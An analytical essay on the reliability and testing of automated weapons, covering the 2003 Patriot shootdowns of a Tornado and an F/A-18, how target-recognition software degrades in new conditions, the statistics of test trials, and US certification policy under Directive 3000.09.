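*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, describes how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. The Tornado, the second of a pair, had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification signal and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, outside the planned targeting procedure, and the missile killed both men in the aircraft.

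The board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board had the flight recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably more reliable. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

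Several other things had gone wrong by then. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board judged that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, although loading them might not have saved the Tornado if its transponder had no power.

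Government Executive's early report *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said the Tornado had reportedly missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. The board criticised the procedures because the people who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly.

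### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's equipment but hurt nobody.

Patriot units had meanwhile begun putting their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The precaution failed on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq.

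The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. Each report made the other more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

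In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The ballistic missile was a false track created by radar interference. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Hawley calls the order tantamount to an order to fire, which may explain why the official account describes it as one.

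In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars could produce these false tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. This undermines the apparent confirmation from the second battery, much as in Jacques's example of two munitions that misidentify the same object.

### What people knew before the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also investigated Patriot's performance. The table combines its findings with those of Hawley, Ding and the British board.

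| Cause | Could people have known beforehand? | Had it appeared in tests, exercises or earlier use? | Was there a limit on use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad | Yes, from intelligence on Iraq's weapons | Yes, tests had shown classification errors | None reported |
| Unreliable Mode 4 identification | Yes | Yes, in many exercises | Only partial: a procedure for aircraft with failed transponders |
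| Hidden fault in the Tornado's transponder | In general yes, but this type of failure emerged afterwards | Not reported | The same procedure, which required the aircrew to know of the fault |
| Missing Mode 1 codes and poor communications | Yes, the equipment had not arrived | Not reported | None: the battery could still fire in self-defence |
| Return routes that ignored Patriot's positions | Yes, the coalition controlled both | Partly: pilots already feared Patriot radars locking on to them | The routes themselves, which were inadequate |
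| Automatic operation among many friendly aircraft | Yes, the coalition planned the flights | Yes, in early studies and reported near misses in 1991 | Guidance in 1984, which the Army later stopped following |
| Training that taught drills and trust in the system | Yes, from published research | Yes, earlier tests had shown similar crew problems | None reported |
| False missile tracks from radar interference | Uncertain | Not clearly | Launchers on standby, after the Tornado's loss |

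Much of this was already known but didn't reach the crews. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical remedies but did not fully solve the problem, and the information never entered crew training, tactics or the units' standing procedures. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that testers had already identified the specific risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The people responsible had assumed that operators would catch such errors but had never tested whether they could.

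Problems with the identification signals were also known before the war. The Defense Science Board says Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Even without a fix, commanders could have limited what a battery inferred from the lack of an identification reply. For example, they could have told a battery with no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters not to fire on a single track that gave no reply until a neighbouring unit had checked it. This rule would have put the battery at some risk from a real anti-radiation missile. How much risk depended on which of these missiles Iraq had, and the British board thought the criteria should have reflected that.

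The designers made the criteria broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. This makes sense for a system that may be deployed anywhere, because narrow criteria could miss an unfamiliar weapon. But in Iraq the broad criteria also covered a Tornado descending to land, and nobody had narrowed them before the war. The sensor threshold on a search munition involves the same trade-off between missing real targets and accepting false ones.

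Training made the crews less likely to catch the error. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The US Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills". After 1991 the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. Yet automation had made their job harder in one respect, because they now had to watch a system that was nearly always right and recognise the rare moment when it was wrong.

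### An assessment that stays in force for weeks

A planner using LOCAAS would choose a search area and a threshold for a flight of about half an hour, and could choose again for the next flight. Patriot's criteria, mode and rules for firing stayed in place day and night and applied to whatever flew past. They were still a pre-mission assessment, because people had judged in advance what would be dangerous and how quickly the battery should respond. But the mission lasted for weeks, and the people who wrote the criteria weren't there to see how conditions differed from what they had expected.

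The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every engagement. Patriot's assigned role was to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, so every aircraft in the sky was a potential false target.

The board points out that with about 60 batteries in the field, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Suppose there were two million, and call the chance of a wrong attack at each sighting *q*. If the sightings were independent, the chance of getting through the month without a wrong attack would be:

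e^(−2,000,000 × *q*)

With *q* at one in a million, the expected number of wrong attacks is two, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of no wrong attacks, *q* would have to be below about one in 19 million. No realistic programme of test flights could demonstrate a rate that low. Real sightings also aren't independent, since an aircraft with a dead transponder is at risk from every battery it passes.

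By Hawley's count, US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, and two of them (18 per cent) were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles at the defended areas and the batteries had engaged them all, two mistakes would have been about 1 per cent of engagements. The Defense Science Board says that a largely automatic system would suit heavy missile attacks of that kind. Patriot's settings were a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

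The coalition could have foreseen that mix, because its planners scheduled most of the traffic. Forecasting it would have given commanders reason to narrow the criteria, require consent for each shot or keep aircraft out of certain areas. Operating conditions are the terrain, weather, traffic, enemy measures and other circumstances for which a force has tested and approved a weapon. When a system is on guard for weeks, somebody has to keep checking that those conditions still hold, including whether the battery has its codes and its radio. The standby order shows that even a sensible adjustment can fail if it leaves another setting in place, because the officer who wanted the launchers ready also had to remember what the batteries would do once they were.

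### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley says getting permission was often too slow against a ballistic missile, and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. Patriot units launched nothing more during the campaign, and there were no more shootdowns. No further ballistic missiles arrived either, so it is unknown whether crews could have defended against them under the restriction. Similar restrictions were in force in 2017.

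The British board made 12 recommendations. The commander who reviewed its work added a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. Both measures address the Tornado's hidden fault. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was still carrying out the recommendations, so its summary contains no results.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called "Weapon Safe" that the US Army added later. When it is on, the system can't engage a track unless an operator explicitly agrees. This serves the purpose of the standby order without the danger that making a launcher ready will fire it. It does not ensure that the operator knows enough to refuse.

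The Army also developed new software and a larger command post to give officers a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's team observed the training for the operational test, which ran into the summer of 2006, and the test itself. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had not reached the required standard before the test began, and the organisers rewrote some events to accommodate them. Hawley points out that poor results from an unprepared crew do not show whether the system or the crew is to blame. The test therefore doesn't prove that the software had failed, but it doesn't show that the problem was solved either. According to Hawley, those requesting the software's release mostly ignored the crew problems.

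Training changed more slowly than equipment. Hawley's team successfully tried a training method based on repeated practice with difficult cases. The Army let units obtain the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the method. Armed Forces Journal reports that, after a later test, the Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

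By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added oversight of firing decisions. Instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise on cases like those of 2003. Hawley considered these real improvements, but similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the test script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people out of Patriot crews before they became fully proficient.

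### Machine, crew or assessment

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits Patriot with destroying all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged, in very crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board broadly agrees, counting eight successes and one probable success. So Patriot did what the Army had sent it to do, and we can infer little about its ability to hit missiles from its shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

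In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. The false track supports the view that they had. In the Tornado case, Central Command stressed the aircraft's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented that engagement, but Patriot's computer applied its criteria as written, and transponder failure was common enough for the coalition to have a procedure for it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

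Others looked first at the crews. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action. More sceptical crews might well have saved both aircraft. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, and both crews had acted as their training encouraged, so replacing them would probably have changed little.

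Ding traces the problem back to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors fix the requirements early, and soldiers try the product only when major changes have become too expensive. This is a good explanation of why known faults stayed in Patriot for years, but a weaker one of why the Army didn't restrict a system it knew to be faulty. The Army could have banned automatic mode without new software, and it had issued guidance of that kind in 1984. Ding also considers the theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems, and finds that it fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown.

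The Tornado shootdown is the clearer failure of assessment. The broad criteria, the unreliable signals and the crowded airspace were all knowable, and so was the missing equipment once the battery had deployed without it. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge, because the people who set up the batteries may not have foreseen the interference. But they had set the launchers to fire automatically on any track that the computer classed as a ballistic missile, after years of tests in which it had sometimes misclassified tracks.

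## Target-recognition software: what a test score says about a new place

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experiment with software for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software did well on data from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

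The 90 per cent in the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated in its news digest, was the software's own estimate of how likely its answers were to be right (its "confidence"), not an earlier test score. Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times later wrote that the software had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions". He blamed the low score on training with the wrong data. Since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, his account doesn't show how much each mattered.

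The experiment is five years old and tested one experimental program, so it does not show how accurate recognition software is today. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy still matters for weapons, because planners use test data to set a search munition's confidence threshold. If the software's confidence scores stay high while its accuracy collapses, the threshold no longer prevents wrong attacks, and the weapon's output does not reveal the problem.

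Patriot's engineers had written down what counted as an anti-radiation missile, so investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. Most current recognition software derives its criteria from labelled example images. Nobody can read those criteria directly from the finished program, so testers have to change the images and see what happens to its answers.

### The vehicle or the ground behind it

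Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested vehicle-recognition software on radar images from places it was not trained on. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather, which makes it attractive for finding targets. Shaya used a public collection of about 97,000 images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle. He trained a neural network to recognise the types in images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland.

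Shaya also trained versions of the network on two sets of altered images, one with a blank square hiding the vehicle and the other with everything except the vehicle blanked out.

| What the network saw | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the training scenes, the network identified the type of vehicle correctly three times in four from the background alone, because the ground around each type was different. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. In new scenes the background was misleading, and hiding it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The background explains only part of the fall in accuracy, since the network shown only the vehicle was still wrong more than two times in three.

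These figures show that a score of 97 per cent can depend heavily on where the testers took their pictures. They don't measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. Picking one of 40 civilian types is harder than telling a radar truck from a lorry, and confusing two kinds of lorry would harm nobody.

Software that recognises military vehicles has the same problem. The standard public test for recognising them from radar images has ten vehicle types. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on it, and still scored 73.3 per cent when given only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each image. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2004. A second network, first trained on a large collection of radar images, also scored 99.1 per cent on the whole images but 79.2 per cent on the frame alone. The usual test score did not show that the second network relied more on the background.

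Shaya then varied the radar's downward angle, keeping the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Simpson reported a similar figure, 25 per cent, for his second sensor, but he gave no accuracy figure for the first, and his sensors may have been of a different kind.

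In practice, a force will have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. To imitate this, Shaya gave the network images of 30 types at the test angle but none of the other ten at that angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on these ten types was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. The network mislabelled nine in ten images of these ten types as one of the 30. It recognised the 30 types 69 per cent of the time, so a tester who checked only those would have had little warning of the errors on the other ten.

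A weapon might mistake a local lorry for a target if the lorry is missing from the library and resembles something on the target list. Shaya suggests that the system compare the viewing angle with those in the images available for each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A munition searching on its own has no analyst to ask, so the equivalent rule would be not to attack when the gap is large.

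### Darkness, camouflage and decoys

Weather affects recognition unevenly. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that find people in drone images for search and rescue. They altered daylight images to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and failing light, each at three strengths. Before testing, they fixed each detector's threshold using clear images, as a rescue team or an armed force would have to do before a mission.

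On one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's two sets of pictures, rain made the three detectors lose at most 11 per cent of the people they had found in clear conditions. At the strongest simulated darkening, roughly a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either set. Simulated darkness might exaggerate the problem, so the researchers also tried 300 real night photographs, in which the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Results in one condition did not predict results in another that looked similar. Heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, but one detector found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and 6 per cent in dust.

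Failing to detect people would matter in a weapon designed to break off when it sees a bystander, because the software gives the same result for a street where it cannot make anyone out as for an empty street. A missed detection doesn't cause a wrong attack by itself. Training on milder darkness raised the share of people found by 6 to 19 percentage points in the darkest simulated pictures, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night photographs.

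Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show a similar weakness in software already in service. Military Times reports that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, this fell below 30 per cent for Maven. The system may have improved since.

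Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested how camouflage affects target recognition in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines finding a vehicle, placing it correctly in the picture and naming it, with a maximum of 100. For the seven types they could test both ways, the score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. When they used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6.

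Those photographs were close-ups from the ground, and a vehicle usually looks much smaller from a drone. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested widely available detectors, none of which had been trained on military images, on 80 new videos of military sites, some filmed from the air. The best score for the aerial videos was 27.1 out of 100, on a more lenient version of the same measure. The researchers recorded all the aerial videos in France and all the ground-level ones in Norway, so they could not separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. Some scores were also low partly because of disagreements about whether a vehicle's outline should include its gun barrel. A military developer should expect to score higher, since these detectors had not been prepared for the job.

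An enemy can also study what the software attacks and change the appearance of its vehicles. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian army trucks painted in stripes to confuse recognition software, whose training images are unlikely to include striped trucks. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys are worth using against weapons with automatic recognition. It is unclear how often either trick works against current software. In Shaya's experiment with missing vehicles, the network usually classified an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar one, which suggests why a decoy might succeed.

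### Why a recognition rate differs from a bomb's accuracy

A bomb's accuracy depends on conditions too, but weaponeers can list most of the ones that matter, such as height, speed, dive angle and jamming of satellite signals. Whether a truck is standing on gravel or grass doesn't change how far a guided bomb lands from its aim point, but it may change how well learned software recognises the truck. Testers can't be sure beforehand which features of a place will affect the software. Jacques's confusion matrix for a search munition treats the error rates as a property of the weapon, but with learned software they also depend on the place.

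The errors also cluster. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos shot in Ukraine. The classifier was right about 78 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy was 81 per cent on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. A force using it in conditions like those of the second video would find it wrong more often than right. It would go on failing for as long as those conditions lasted, unlike a bomb, whose misses usually scatter around the aim point from one drop to the next.

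Software updates are the third difference. Engineers who change a bomb's fuze can retest only the fuze, but further training can alter a network's answers to any image. Liezenga and colleagues gave several detectors extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities. One detector's score on aerial military videos rose from 17.5 to 27.1, while its score on ground-level videos fell from 26.9 to 18.9. Its score on all the videos together went from 27.1 to 26.7, so someone who compared only the overall scores might have missed both changes.

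Better software reduces these problems but has not removed them. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of detectors for landmines lying on the surface, every detector lost accuracy when conditions differed from those in its training data. The loss depended more on the type of detector than on the size of its network. Pictures of the new place can also help. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4 to 23 per cent improvement in detecting vehicles from the air, compared with training on the original area alone. A force might be able to do the same with reconnaissance pictures if it has time to collect them, adapt the software and test the result before the mission.

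### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose testers present the software with 300 civilian vehicles and it never orders an attack. If the chance of a wrong attack at each vehicle is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set a 95 per cent upper bound by finding the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

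The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, the bound is 1 per cent, so the true error rate could still be that high.

Suppose the weapon meets 40 civilian vehicles on a mission. If the error rate is 1 per cent per vehicle, the upper end of what the trials allow, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent. The true figure may be far lower. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it would be 0.4 per cent. But 300 trials are too few to reliably distinguish good weapons from mediocre ones, because software that errs on average once in 300 encounters would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record.

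| Independent trials without a wrong attack | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of at least one wrong decision among 40 vehicles, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

Getting the last figure below 5 per cent takes about 2,340 trials without a wrong attack. A single wrong attack in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent and the figure for 40 vehicles to 47 per cent. Only encounters with objects that the weapon should leave alone count towards *n*, so a hundred correct attacks on tanks provide no evidence about how often it would wrongly attack lorries.

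The bound also applies only to encounters like those in the trials. Shaya's network had an error rate of about 3 per cent in its training scenes and 77 per cent in new ones. Testing it on thousands more images from the training scenes would have made the 3 per cent estimate more precise without showing how often the network would be wrong in new scenes.

The trials must also be independent, and testers can easily break this condition without noticing. If they drive 30 lorries past the sensor ten times each, they have 300 results. But if the software gives the same result each time a particular lorry passes, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. Frames from one video are not independent either, as the three videos from Ukraine show.

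Clustering affects the mission as well as the test. If the 40 vehicles are identical lorries in a convoy, the software may get all of them right or all of them wrong. With an average error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong decision is then closer to 1 per cent than to the 33 per cent expected if errors were independent, but if the software got one lorry wrong, it would probably get the rest wrong too.

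When software is updated, testers can't simply add the old version's trials to the new version's. If developers keep revising the software until a version passes, that version's error-free record is weaker evidence than it looks. A version with a 1 per cent error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without an error. Among twenty unrelated versions with that error rate, the chance that at least one passes is almost two in three. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping fresh images for the final version, much as the Air Force Research Laboratory could hold back half of its LOCAAS test data.

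Past trials, however many, cannot establish the limits of what an enemy may do next. Once the enemy starts painting trucks or moving them among civilian traffic, the encounters no longer come from the population that the testers sampled. Simulation can supply thousands of inexpensive trials, including some with invented camouflage, but its results depend on how well it matches real conditions. The detectors that improved in simulated darkness still failed at night, so simulated trials should not be counted as if they were real.

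### US test guidance and the office that oversees testing

A Pentagon directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and two other documents give more detail on testing systems that use AI. In December 2024, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, issued a manual on operational testing, in which ordinary military users try a system under realistic combat conditions. In February 2025, the Pentagon's research and engineering staff issued a guidebook on developmental testing, the earlier trials that help engineers find and fix faults. Both documents treat testing as continuing throughout a system's life, since new data or software can change how the system behaves.

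This advice is sensible for software whose errors depend on the place and the version, but it is expensive to follow. Three hundred independent encounters in each of ten kinds of terrain and weather would mean 3,000 trials, and an update might require repeating many of them. Each weapon programme sets its own performance requirements, so a commander cannot learn from the guidance alone what error rate a weapon has met, or where.

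In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). DOT&E approves test plans for major programmes, examines the results independently and reports to Congress. In his memorandum, Hegseth described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies carry out most operational tests, so the order did not directly halve the amount of testing.

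The cuts could still matter a good deal for learned software. Someone has to check whether the test images came from one site, whether the trials were independent and whether the version in use is the one the testers saw. A military service that wants a weapon quickly has less reason to check these things than an outside office does. In the Patriot case, DOT&E's director reported the shortfall in operator training. The office has continued to publish its annual reports since the cuts. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether any AI-enabled weapon has received less scrutiny, because many of the detailed results are secret.

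### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would make testing the main safeguard. Her 2019 essay in *Technology and Society*, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons", argues against requiring "meaningful human control" of every attack and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. She objects that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. It could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching a screen until impact with a chance to abort. People do the second task badly because they must absorb a lot of information and decide within seconds.

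Two incidents support her argument. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq, who had full control of their weapons, mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. In 1999 planners supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse in Belgrade, and an American guided bomb hit the nearby Chinese embassy, killing three journalists. The decisive human error in that case came well before the flight, when people chose and approved the target.

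Cummings therefore wants certification at two levels. Before an attack, senior people would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Separately, manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it resists hacking. She would end US weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, giving them a stronger reason to test honestly.

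She called the computer vision of 2019 "deeply flawed" in changing environments, and thought people should keep identifying moving and unexpected targets until weapons could meet the standard. She thought only weapons used against fixed, well-mapped targets were ready, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. But people choose the Tomahawk's target, so its record provides little evidence that engineers can certify a weapon's choice of what to attack, although it does show that they can certify a weapon's ability to reach a known place.

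A harder problem is what "similar circumstances" means. Maven's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84 per cent are averages, and Maven did far worse in bad weather. A weapon could beat human pilots on average and still do much worse than them at dusk or among unfamiliar lorries. Cummings could reply that a certificate should specify the conditions it covers, which fits her first level of certification. Somebody would then have to check before launch that those conditions apply, and consider what happens if they change during the flight.

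Proving superiority would also take many trials. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots wrongly attack civilian vehicles once in 1,000 encounters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon does no worse would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake, in every kind of place the certificate covers. A fault in recognition software is present in every munition that runs it, whereas pilots don't all make the same mistake, so the software warrants stricter testing even though a supporter of certification could fairly answer that no air force tests its pilots to that standard. Cummings herself wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Tests like Shaya's have since made some of the causes easier to find, but they have not produced an agreed way to certify a weapon.

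Critics also object that no recognition test can determine whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Cummings leaves that judgement to the people who approve the target, but it may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. She suggests that a future weapon might detect a child in the last seconds and divert, which a missile under present forms of human control cannot do. This would be an advantage over a pilot who has already released a bomb, but it would depend on software reliably detecting people in poor light, smoke and dust, where the search-and-rescue detectors often failed.

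Her evidence about human error is strongest against relying on a veto in the final seconds, and weaker against relying on an operator who has several minutes and a separate source of information, such as a second drone with a different sensor. Armed forces can also use both safeguards. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists certification alongside limits on target types, duration and area, and means of stopping a weapon after launch. A certificate is of limited use for software that may fail outside its test conditions, unless another measure keeps the weapon within those conditions.

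## US Directive 3000.09: approving a weapon before anyone chooses it

Since 2012, a US policy called Directive 3000.09 has required something like Cummings's certification. Officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop them, and again before anyone uses them. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sets rules for testing, training and use. Many of these rules also apply to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The policy does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

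Officials may approve a type of weapon years before a weaponeer considers it for a particular target. When they approve it, the officials know how it performed in tests, but not where a commander will want to launch it. The weaponeer may never have seen those test results, despite knowing where and when the weapon would be launched.

### What the 2023 text requires

Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but the Department did not define "appropriate". Officials reviewing a design look for human judgement in planning attacks as well as in using the weapon. This suggests that a person who chooses the area, the hours and the target profile can satisfy the rule without seeing the target. If so, much of the human judgement happens in the pre-mission assessment.

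The Directive does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further action by an operator. However, a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The Directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It gives no error rate, but it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never attacked would make no unintended attacks but could not achieve its mission. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable level, just as the planner in Kish's method sets a cap on wrong attacks.

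The directive's definition of failure is usefully broad. It includes human error, problems in how crew and machine interact, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. Patriot's shooting down of the Tornado in 2003 would count as a failure, even though the system's computer applied its criteria as written.

The most important rule after launch is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For example, jamming might stop a munition from working out its position while it searches an area of 20 square kilometres. It can no longer reliably stay inside that area, so it must contact an operator or give up the attack. If the jamming has also cut the radio link, it must give up the attack.

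However, the Directive sets no maximum area or time, so a commander who intends to search 400 square kilometres complies as fully as one who intends to search four. The rule also works only for limits that the weapon can measure. A munition carries a clock and usually has a position fix, but it may be unable to detect that the roads are busier than the planners expected. Similarly, if its people-detector fails at dusk, the weapon might not detect the failure.

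Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, later changes must go through further testing, mainly to confirm that critical safety features still work. The testing office, DOT&E, directs this testing. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. In principle, these requirements address the main problem with learned software, whose errors change with both the version and the place. But the Department also wants engineers to be able to reprogram these weapons quickly, and each correction produces a version that the original tests didn't cover.

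The services must certify that operators have been trained. They must also review training and procedures periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The order to bring Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003 shows why operators need that distinction.

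Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field of warfare, must also use each weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, certification, training, procedures and approval. This requirement is the Directive's closest link between the assessment of a weapon and its use on a mission. The Directive does not specify who compares the tested conditions with those of the mission, when they do so, or what record they keep.

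### The senior review

The approval procedure has two stages. The first comes before formal development, when the Department commits to engineering a product. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations and includes sending prototypes into use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
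| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
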